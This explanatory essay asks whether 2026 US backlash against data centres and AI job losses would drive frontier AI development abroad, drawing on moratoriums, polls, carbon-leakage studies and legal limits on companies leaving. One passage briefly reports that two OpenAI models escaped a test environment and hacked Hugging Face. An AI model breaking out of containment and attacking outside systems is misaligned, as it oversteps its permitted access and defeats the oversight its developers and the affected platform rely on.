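# Would a backlash against AI job losses move frontier AI development abroad?

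## What the backlash asks for and what could move

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time and the work of training them. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. Their models write software, draft documents and do other tasks that until recently people were paid to do, and many voters now see them as a threat to their jobs. In the United States, this worry has joined a broader political resistance to AI, which began to change the law in 2026. Towns banned data centres, and New York's governor froze some of the permits that the largest data centres need. Candidates who had called for a halt to construction also won elections for governor.

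Such measures might slow frontier AI, and they might also send it to places that want the investment more. The difference matters for safety as well as for jobs, because a project that leaves one country can move to another with weaker rules. But some parts of frontier AI are much easier to move than others.

### Compute, companies, researchers and deployment

Compute, the part that voters can see, consists of the specialised chips that run AI models and the data centres that house, power and cool them. Builders measure a data centre by the electricity it can draw. A 50-megawatt data centre is already large, but the biggest projects now run to several gigawatts. One gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

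Companies train an AI model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and each question or task takes a little computation. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power, since no customer is waiting for an answer. Inference benefits from being near users, although a data centre can serve customers in another country without much trouble. The largest proposed data centres are meant for training and inference, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, citing the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, put the US share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 74.5% by performance, with China at 14.1%. Disputes over data centres in states such as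 Ohio or Texas therefore concern the country with most of the world's supply.

A company can also move its legal seat or management, or open its new offices elsewhere, without moving its chips. Researchers can move without their company. A fairly small number of people know how to train these models well, and where they work can depend on their visas, families and choice of employers. Deployment, which means offering a finished model to users, moves when a developer stops selling in a market or starts serving it from outside.

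Each of these can move without the others. A firm with its head office in San Francisco can train a model in Texas, employ researchers in London and sell the result in Germany. A rule that heavily burdens its data centres may not move anything else.

### What voters and governments did in 2026

Americans have become more negative about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five differently worded surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Among adults under 30 it is now 55%, mainly because they fear AI will take jobs.

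Workers have also become more worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share who fear technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27% in Gallup's polling. Nearly two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, so people still seem surer that others will lose jobs to AI than that they will.

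Employers' actions so far are harder to interpret. By the middle of 2026, technology companies were citing AI more often than any other reason for their job cuts, according to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*. The same column warned of "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway and hope that the stock market rewards them. Its firmer evidence comes from payroll records covering 4.6 million workers, which a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson released that summer. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment was shrinking by 3.8% a year. Across all ages, employment in those occupations had fallen by only 0.2% in a year, while employment in the least exposed occupations had grown by 0.1%. The losses were small overall and fell on the young, which fits the mood of the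 under-30s in the Pew survey.

Governments, meanwhile, acted on data centres. Maine came close to imposing the first statewide moratorium. Maine State Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred towns and state agencies from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more before November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. She wrote in Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* that she would have signed a version that exempted one $550 million project at a closed mill in the town of Jay. On the day of the veto, she signed a law that excludes data centres from the state's business development tax incentives.

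New York went further in July, though not as far as the headlines suggested. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 suspends discretionary environmental permits from one state agency for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more. It exempts sites that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine, education or certain research, as well as applications the agency had already judged complete, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental review. Hochul spoke of about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It also leaves local permits alone, so a project that needs no discretionary state approval may be able to go ahead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) expected this gap to become one of the main issues for developers. New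 York is a small market, whereas Virginia, the largest, had 11,275 megawatts in operation, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the data centres in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and, in Maine, three six-month pauses. They defeated 13 that would have helped data centres, such as rezonings and statements of support. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain developments. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents approved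 a ban and recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project.

The results are lopsided, but they don't come from a fair sample of the country. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports from Ballotpedia's September count that residents had put 31 of the first 38 measures on the ballot by petition, which happens only where enough people are angry to gather signatures. Nine of the 40 results were advisory only. Campaigners filed one statewide measure for 2026, an Ohio constitutional amendment against data centres above 25 megawatts, but did not collect the 413,487 signatures it needed. Still, the wider public leans the same way. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. National estimates of opposition to a local data centre run from 57% in a post-election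 poll by Rasmussen Reports (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*) to 76% in the NBC News exit poll.

For frontier AI, Texas probably matters more than any of the 41 local votes. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt data centre permits. He lost in November anyway, to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine want pauses too, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a 6,400-megawatt site under construction in Texas will mostly serve Anthropic. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.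 That is much more compute than New York could have withheld.

### How much of this is about jobs

The texts of these measures hardly mention displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to automation. Maine's bill set up a council to study data centres, with the goals of protecting electricity customers, keeping the grid reliable, limiting environmental harm and allowing suitably sited development. New York's order is based on the argument that ordinary customers should not pay for the grid upgrades that large users require, and it starts a review of energy, water, air, noise and the burden on disadvantaged communities. Hochul's summary, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026), was that data centres threaten to "hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources, and create uncertainty". The local measures are similar. Grove City, Ohio,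 now requires a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry, Ohio, wants financial guarantees from large data centre developers who seek tax incentives.

Where jobs do come up, they tend to be an argument for building data centres. Mills vetoed the Maine bill because the Jay project promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones in a town that had lost its mill. The New York legislature's bill, which sets a lower threshold of 20 megawatts and which Hochul had not signed by August, does include labour clauses. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* describes these as wage and apprenticeship requirements for the people who build the data centres. They don't cover office workers whose employers have bought AI systems.

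Job losses feature more prominently in polls, and how much more depends on the question. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 71% of adults opposed a local data centre and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. A month later, Gallup asked opponents of data centres to explain why in their own words. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* reports a May survey that showed 1,000 people, both supporters and opponents, a list of considerations and had them tick all that they would think about. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew survey that asked whether data centres were mostly good or mostly bad for five things.

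| Concern | Gallup: opponents' own reasons | Verasight: ticked from a list | Kennedy: "mostly bad" for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water | 18% energy use, 18% water use; about 20% bills and other costs | 58.8% (higher prices) | 50% (home energy costs) |
| Pollution and environment | 16% | 50.4% | 54% |
| Land, traffic, quality of life | about 20% | not on the list | 49% |
| Local tax revenue | some mention taxpayer funds | 26.7% (as a gain) | 21% |
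| Local jobs | no figure | 27.1% (as a gain) | 24% |
| Job losses from AI | no figure; concerns about AI are a residual group | 43.7% | not in the question |

The row on local jobs covers whether a data centre brings work to the town, not whether the models inside it will replace people. Gallup and Verasight look far apart on that second question, but the format of their questions probably explains most of the gap. People answering an open question name what comes to mind first, which is the electricity bill. When people are shown a list, 43.7% also tick job losses. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, so that figure is a generous measure of how many people care, but the open question doesn't show that hardly anyone does.

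Changes over time offer a better test. If fear of losing jobs to AI were driving opposition to data centres, the two should rise together. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, found in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* that 61% opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in March, while expectations of what AI will do to the country had barely changed. Those expectations were bleak on jobs, but bleaker on privacy and children's safety online. Pew's figures are consistent with this. Between January and August, the share who thought data centres mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose by 19 points, and for the environment by 15, but for local jobs by nine.

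The Platformer column, by contrast, holds that a primary anxiety behind the opposition is the fear that AI will eliminate or change people's jobs. It cites layoffs and payroll data, but nothing that links individuals' fears for their jobs to their views of data centres. A better reason to take the idea seriously is that a council has power over land, water and noise but none over layoffs at an insurance company. A resident who dreads automation will find no measure about it on the ballot but may well find one about a data centre, and that measure will cite only matters the council can regulate. Campaigners are freer to mix motives. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that welcomed the New York bill, complained that data centres "threaten our jobs, and raise our electricity bills".

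The stated reasons for opposing data centres probably understate concern about job displacement, but they would have to understate it by a great deal for it to match concern about bills and the environment. The United States does have a displacement backlash, in the sense of resistance driven at least partly by fear of automation, but the data centre votes reflect it only loosely.

The distinction affects where compute ends up, because money can settle a complaint about electricity bills. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro responded to public anger with an executive order that imposes conditions on developers rather than a ban. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, talks of getting communities "a good deal", and Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for places that host its data centres. Developers who pay for their own grid connections may still be able to build in many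 places. But no comparable payment would satisfy someone who expects to lose their job to the AI that a data centre runs, so if layoffs mount, the opposition could become much harder to settle with money.

### Rules on building and rules on use

A ban on data centres would be a roundabout way for a government to protect jobs. An insurer in Ohio could still automate its claims desk by buying the service over the internet from a data centre in Virginia or Norway. The ban affects where the chips are, and could protect the claims clerks only by raising the price of AI. Holger Mueller, an analyst interviewed in *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation* (Crimmins, 2026), expects a shortage of data centres to make AI computing more expensive. More expensive AI would replace fewer people, but that effect would be spread over every customer, most of them far from the town that voted for the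 ban.

By contrast, a rule on use, such as a limit on employers' freedom to replace staff with AI, would reach every employer in the legislature's territory, wherever the model ran. The developer would lose some sales there, but it would gain nothing by moving its chips, researchers or head office, because the rule would still apply to its customers. The insurer, however, might move its claims work to a place without the rule.

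Rules on building therefore put pressure on compute to move but do little about displacement, while rules on use address displacement directly and give compute hardly any reason to move. A government could combine the two, and the federal moratorium bill does something similar: it would halt construction until Congress passes laws that protect workers, among others. But nearly everything that states and towns adopted in 2026 was a rule on building. Most of the evidence on relocation will therefore be about compute, and evidence that compute moves easily would be weak evidence that companies or researchers do.

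### How to count what moves

When a rule stops a project, the developer may build it in another part of the same country, build it abroad, or give it up. The *domestic diversion* rate is the share of blocked activity that reappears in another city or state of the same country. The *leakage rate* is the share that reappears in another country. Whatever is left over is the real reduction. If a rule blocks an amount B, of which D goes to other states and A goes abroad, then

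domestic diversion = D / B  
leakage rate = A / B  
real reduction = (B − D − A) / B

In an invented example, a rule blocks 10 gigawatts of planned data centres. Developers build 6 gigawatts in other states and 1.5 abroad, and 2.5 never get built. Domestic diversion is 60%, leakage is 15% and the real reduction is 25%. A critic of the rule could truthfully say that three-quarters of the blocked capacity went elsewhere, but that would not be an exodus, because most of that capacity went to other states, where the same federal law applies.

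The effect on safety depends on how much of the 1.5 gigawatts goes to countries with weaker AI rules, since moving capacity to a country with equally strict rules changes little. If 1 of the 1.5 gigawatts goes somewhere with weaker rules, a tenth of the capacity the rule blocked ends up under weaker supervision, which has to be weighed against the quarter that is not built at all. It also matters how that capacity is used. Training new frontier models under lax rules is a different worry from answering customers' questions with a model whose developer tested it at home.

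Real cases are messier than this, mainly because B is hard to know. Requests to connect data centres to New York's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026, but developers often file requests in several places for one project, and many requests would have come to nothing even without the governor's order. Counting them all as blocked would overstate both the reduction and the diversion. A project that resumes after a year's pause has been delayed, not lost or moved. And a data centre that opens abroad counts as leakage only if it would not have opened there anyway, and the American companies were already building overseas before any town in Ohio voted.

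The rates also depend on how many states adopt the rule. If one state refuses data centres, developers can build in the other 49, so diversion should be high and leakage low. As more states join, especially large ones like Texas, domestic sites run short, and each further gigawatt has to be built abroad or not at all. Low leakage after New York's order would therefore be weak evidence that leakage would be low under a national moratorium. Mueller thinks that capacity refused in some states will be built in others, or in Canada or Mexico, and that "the data centers will get built". He is predicting a real reduction of zero. He does not say how much of the capacity would go to other states and how much to other countries, though the effect on safety depends almost entirely on that split.

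## The view that restrictions would send development abroad

Many opponents of moratoriums share Mueller's expectation that a data centre refused in one place will be built in another, and the politicians among them usually name China as the winner. When New York announced its pause in July, Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said "China wins", according to Fox Business' *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at a free-market think tank in Washington, backed Fetterman in R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* and predicted that some firms and jobs would probably leave the state. In Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), Thierer also criticises the federal moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March,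 and suggests renaming it the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act".

Nat Purser makes a more careful case in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Purser works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders's worries, and wants Congress to fund a body that would carry out mandatory evaluations of frontier models. Purser's objection is that a halt to construction would not slow AI enough to matter, and would cost the United States some of its influence over the technology. With the points that other critics add, the argument runs like this:

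1. Demand for AI continues after a government refuses a data centre.
2. Developers can spend the same money on a site somewhere else.
3. Some other government will welcome them.
4. The halt therefore moves the data centre, and the place that refused it gives up its influence over the design and operation.

Few people on either side dispute that demand for computing would continue under restrictions. Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, points out that banks, hospitals and streaming services still need computing power after a town bans new data centres, and that the town still uses their services. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), which favours closer supervision of data centres, also says that slower construction will not end the demand. But if a national halt made computing scarce and expensive, customers would buy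 less of it, and some of the blocked capacity would never be built anywhere.

Purser compares data centres with nuclear weapons to argue that capital can move easily. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons require rare materials that governments can control. A data centre requires land, electricity, cooling, fibre-optic cable and chips, and only the most advanced chips are easy to restrict. This is a good argument about future data centres, but it is weaker for existing ones, which a ban on new construction would not affect. Most of the world's AI clusters are already in the United States.

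The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that people who develop the most advanced AI applications may also have to move to regions with enough data centres. That seems much less likely than the data centres themselves moving, because a programmer in Boston can rent chips in Texas over the internet.

Several governments would be glad to host data centres that Americans refuse. Purser mentions the Gulf states, which see AI as a source of income after oil, and Saudi Arabia's $40 billion for AI investments. Purser also cites Singapore, which paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 while Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. These hosts still have little capacity, though. Purser gives a projection that the whole Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. The site under construction in Texas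 that will mostly serve Anthropic is alone nearly twice as large as that. The region would have to build much faster than projected to host what a few big American states turned away.

What a place loses by refusing a data center depends on what it could have controlled. Depp's argument concerns the town, which can bargain over noise, water and design only if the developer comes. That loss is real, but the voters of Piqua presumably knew that a ban would leave them nothing to bargain over. It also has no bearing on AI safety, since town councils don't inspect models. Purser's argument concerns the country, which gains leverage from having the compute on its own territory. That leverage could matter a great deal, but the United States loses it only if the compute goes abroad.

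### Two meanings of "China wins"

President Trump predicted that New York's pause would send data centres both abroad and to other states. Combs (2026), in *Trump criticises New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*, quotes his warning that the United States would lose data centres and AI "to China, and other countries". Reisman (2026), in *Trump knocks Hochul's data center moratorium*, quotes his remark that Alabama, Florida, Texas, Arizona and many other states were now courting the companies. Companies facing a ban in one state are far more likely to move to a state such as Alabama than to China.

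The claim that "China wins" could mean that American companies would build in China what they cannot build at home. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* comes close to this when it claims that Inner Mongolia or Guizhou would gladly absorb every megawatt that Virginia or Texas turns down. But US export controls keep the best American chips out of China, and a Chinese province that builds more data centres will use them for Chinese companies' work. It would probably have built them anyway. The retired senators Saxby Chambliss, a Republican, and Kent Conrad, a Democrat, write in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026) that China is preparing to double its data centre capacity by 2030. That plan does not depend on American restrictions, so little of the new capacity would count as leakage.

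The phrase could also mean that American developers would slow down while Chinese ones carried on. This worry is more plausible, but it isn't about relocation. It depends on a large, real reduction in American compute, which is inconsistent with the relocation argument. Chambliss and Conrad nonetheless make both arguments, writing that "a ban here does not stop AI from being built" and also that bans are an existential threat to American competitiveness.

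The two claims are compatible if some of the blocked capacity moves, some arrives late and some is never built. Schrager, an economist at the Manhattan Institute, takes roughly this position in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*. Schrager thinks a state's control over data centres is largely an illusion because another state will build them, but also that the friction restrictions create slows growth. A developer that has to find a new site, apply for a new grid connection and negotiate with a new council may end up with the same data centre a year or two later. That delay could matter more than the final location to a country worried about a rival.

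### Pollution havens and carbon leakage

Economists have studied the same problem for decades with factories and pollution rules. The pollution haven hypothesis holds that if countries trade freely, polluting industries will end up in those with lax rules. The pollution haven effect is a more modest claim, that stricter rules push some production abroad. The effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false, because wages, ports, skills and customers may influence where factories locate more than pollution rules do.

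Carbon leakage is the version that concerns greenhouse gases. *Carbon Leakage in a European Power System with Inhomogeneous Carbon Prices* (2021) describes how a tax lowers emissions in one country and raises them in another as energy-intensive industries move to cut their costs. A regulated factory can also lose customers to a foreign rival, or its owner can build the next factory abroad. Lower demand for fuel at home can make coal and oil cheaper for other countries, which then burn more. Each of these has a counterpart in AI. For example, if American data centres bought fewer chips, manufacturers would have more to sell to other countries, as far as export controls allowed.

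The developer's decision comes down to a comparison. Let v be the value of a project at the developer's preferred site, c the cost that a rule adds there, and m the extra cost of building somewhere else, including lost time. The developer chooses whichever of these is largest:

stay = v − c  
move = v − m  
give up = 0

A carbon price or a fee for grid upgrades makes staying more expensive, but the developer stays as long as the added cost is less than both the cost of moving and the value of the project. A ban removes the option of staying, so the developer moves if the project is worth more than the cost of moving and otherwise abandons it.

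Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre would be worth $10 billion to its developer, and that building it would cost an extra $1 billion in another state or an extra $4 billion abroad. The developer would pay a $500 million charge rather than move. A state ban would lead it to build in another state, and a national ban would lead it to build abroad, where the data centre would still be worth $6 billion. With the same extra costs, a smaller project worth $3 billion would also move to another state under a state ban, but the developer would cancel it under a national ban. The relocation argument is therefore strongest for the most valuable projects, which probably include training frontier models.

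Governments can also make it harder for companies to move development abroad. According to Purser, the Sanders bill would restrict exports of computing infrastructure to countries without comparable AI rules. Trump opposes moratoriums, but he has threatened a tax with a similar effect. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that on 20 November the president promised a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries and said that a proposed data centre in Finland would not go ahead. Trump gave no details and had not yet discussed the idea with officials. If a national moratorium came with such a tax, more of the blocked projects would be cancelled rather than moved abroad.

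### What the carbon studies found

The best evidence comes from the EU's Emissions Trading System. Since 2005 it has required power stations and heavy industry to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade the permits, which gives carbon a price. Economists ran simulations both before and after the system began, and these usually predicted that such policies would cause leakage equal to about 5% to 25% of the emissions saved.

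Studies of what actually happened have mostly found less carbon leakage. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) studied companies that already operated in several countries, where leakage should be easiest to find because they could shift production between countries. They had regional emissions data for 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, including 261 regulated by the EU's emissions trading system. They found no sign that emissions had moved out of Europe, even to countries with lax climate policies or within energy-intensive companies.

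Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked at trade instead. If carbon costs had driven production away, Europe should have imported more carbon-intensive goods. They found no evidence of this either. The result is more informative because some industries faced high costs. *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, an earlier, preliminary analysis by Naegele and Zaklan, estimated that carbon accounted for anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of a product's final price.

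French manufacturers regulated under the EU emissions trading system cut pollution at home instead of moving production abroad. A study by Colmer and colleagues, summarised by the asset manager Mirova, compared them with similar unregulated manufacturers between 1996 and 2012. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% in the system's first phase and 16% in its second, with no detectable fall in employment or output and no significant increase in imports.

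Leakage was low partly because the rule was less strict than it looked. For about its first ten years, the system had too many permits and prices were low, and the EU gave many permits away to industries it thought might leave. Another reason is that factories benefit from being near suppliers, skilled workers and other factories, an effect economists call agglomeration. A firm in a good cluster will therefore accept a fairly costly rule rather than leave. *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation* (2026) cites a model that uses agglomeration to explain why researchers have had trouble confirming the pollution haven hypothesis.

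Studies that end in 2012 or 2014 could also easily miss slower effects. A steel company does not abandon a working furnace because of a new carbon charge, but it may build the next one elsewhere. Permit prices have risen a great deal since 2018, and the EU now gives away fewer permits. There is already some evidence of a shift abroad. European multinationals that faced higher carbon prices at home have invested less there, while emissions at their African subsidiaries have risen and their total worldwide investment has not changed.

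Metals are the clearest exception among industries. Germany's metal producers grew substantially faster than they would have if carbon costs had changed equally at home and abroad. Energy is a large part of the cost of metal, and buyers don't much mind where the metal comes from. Production also shifted more readily between EU countries than out of the EU, which is similar to domestic diversion.

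Frontier training, like metal production, uses a great deal of electricity, and the finished model costs almost nothing to ship. But chips account for much more of the cost than electricity does, so cheap power abroad attracts AI developers less than it attracts aluminium smelters. A site that can run the chips a year earlier is probably worth more to them than one with cheaper power.

The carbon studies are useful evidence about conditions on data centres, such as Shapiro's in Pennsylvania. A developer can meet the conditions and stay, as the French factories did, and the extra cost is small next to what a frontier company expects to earn. The studies are poor evidence about bans, because Dechezleprêtre and colleagues concluded only that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage, and no European factory in these studies faced a ban. It is a stretch to cite them as evidence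 that a national moratorium would cause no exodus, or to cite the pollution haven hypothesis as evidence that New York's fees and reviews would cause one.

### Threats to leave

Companies' own statements might seem better evidence than factories of whether AI development would move abroad. Among frontier developers, OpenAI has the longest record of exit threats, which are statements or hints that a company will leave a jurisdiction if a rule is adopted.

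In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Act came into force in August 2024, and OpenAI stayed. A year later it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that helps developers show they comply with the Act, according to its letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom (OpenAI 2025). It did hold some products back, such as its video generator Sora, which reached users in the EU more than two months after it reached Americans.

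The next dispute concerned SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols and let the state sue them over serious harm. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. This was more a prediction about other people than a threat by the company to leave. Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any developer that did business in the state. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

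In 2025, OpenAI wanted to put a new for-profit company at its centre, which was a condition of $19 billion in funding, and California's attorney general was examining the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that executives had talked about leaving if the state obstructed the plan. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. In October, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let a revised plan go ahead, and OpenAI kept its head office in San Francisco.

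Meanwhile California was working on SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. OpenAI lobbied against it and warned in its letter to Newsom that too many rules could leave California behind "other states or even countries". Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. It requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, generally within 15 days.

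Less than a year later, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wants the law to require companies to monitor new models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their security throughout development. The request came a month after OpenAI learned that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might still be needed. A large company that gained such an advantage would have less reason to move abroad to avoid the law.

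OpenAI never left, but that does not show that it couldn't have. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and the attorneys general allowed the restructuring, so the condition for leaving never arose in either case. The threats may have helped bring about those outcomes. The AI Act and SB 53 are better tests, because they became law and OpenAI remained. But publishing a safety framework is a very small burden for a large developer compared with giving up the European market or rebuilding its staff in another state. OpenAI's decision to stay is good evidence that reporting rules don't drive out the biggest companies, but hardly any evidence about what they would do if a government forbade them to train a model.

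None of these disputes was about data centres, where a developer has less need to threaten anyone. A company that dislikes New York's pause can build its next data centre in another state without announcing that it had considered New York. Counting the threats that companies carried out would miss nearly all such moves, just as a study of Europe's existing factories would miss the ones that firms decided to build elsewhere.

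## The view that frontier companies could not leave

OpenAI's hints about leaving assumed that the choice would be its own. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research in February 2026, Anders Woodruff argues instead that the president could easily stop a frontier company from leaving the United States and probably would, so companies cannot credibly threaten to leave to fend off regulation. If so, Americans hostile to AI could win rules much stricter than a duty to publish safety plans without driving the companies out.

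### What a company would have to take

Woodruff considers a company that wants to be free of the American government altogether. Moving its head office to Paris would not be enough, because if it kept renting computing from Amazon or Microsoft, it would still depend on firms that obey orders from Washington. It would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property abroad too. Its most valuable intellectual property is its models' weights, the parameters that training produces.

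The president can use the Export Administration Regulations to stop companies from moving their chips abroad. These are the Commerce Department's rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. They already cover advanced AI chips, and the president can change what they cover at will. A company that ships its own chips overseas is legally exporting them, even if it doesn't sell them. The government has used the same rules against Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

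The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would let the president stop a company from moving its money abroad. Under the act, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, provided there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. That phrase has been interpreted broadly in the past, and Woodruff expects it to cover the loss of frontier AI to another country. A company could hardly move without signing a foreign lease or opening a foreign bank account, so the act would apply even if the company left all its chips behind.

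A president could use either power without a new vote of Congress, but would need one to nationalise an AI company, so keeping a company in the country is much easier than taking it over. Executives who defied the orders could go to prison.

Woodruff doesn't think a frontier company could leave the United States secretly. Chip smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, and the company would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of employees. It could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad with whoever was willing to come. But it would need new chips, and Washington could threaten to deny American equipment and software to any manufacturer that sold to it. It would lose its American investors. Any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to avoid it, so even paying salaries would be hard. If its leaders smuggled the weights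 out, a very capable model would appear without the long training run that normally comes first, and investigators would know where to look. Woodruff thinks only a company extremely far ahead of its rivals could survive all this.

In March, Leicht reached much the same conclusion in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, mostly without relying on the president. The Pentagon had just announced that it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the company, and some in Europe were talking about luring it there. Leicht pointed out that Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online through a single 2.2-gigawatt project, while the EU's entire public stock of AI computing came to roughly 57,000 accelerators. The chips differ, so the ratio is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Anthropic was also preparing to go public and would have had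 to start again in a smaller market. These reasons strengthen the case because they would hold even if Washington did nothing to stop a move.

### Renting, rebuilding and leaving one by one

One objection from readers who commented on Woodruff's essay was that frontier companies do not necessarily run their own data centres, so a company could move to Europe and keep using American ones. Nothing in the law clearly forbids this. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department has long held that using software over the internet is not an export, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think the department lacks it.

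Even so, the objection does little to weaken the view, because leaving would not make the company any freer. American rules can already apply to a company based on where its headquarters is. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever its sites are. Leicht expects the administration would find a way to cut a newly European Anthropic off from computing in the United States. A company that had angered the president by leaving would be relying on a legal gap that the president was trying to close.

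Another commenter argued that in two years or more, the location of today's chips won't matter, only where companies install new ones. Nvidia, the leading designer, has most of its chips made outside the United States. But the US government claims authority over chips made anywhere with American technology, so a company that had fallen out of favor could not escape US rules simply by ordering from Taiwan. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the Bureau kept this worldwide reach when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026.

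With the government's full approval, a company could install most of its new chips abroad over several years, and the final break would then cost it far less. Woodruff predicts that gradual moves would also provoke Washington, but what the government did later in 2026 mostly counts against this. The possibility of a gradual move therefore remains an objection to the view that companies could not leave.

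Another objection is that staff could leave even if their companies could not. Mistral, a French AI company whose founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, hires from American laboratories and buys American chips, and Washington has not tried to stop it. Woodruff concedes that people can leave, but replies that they cannot bring enough chips, money or intellectual property with them to catch up, and that mass departures would draw a response that the small number of moves to Mistral has not. This concession may matter more than it seems to, because the president can keep a company in the country while some of the people who make it valuable leave.

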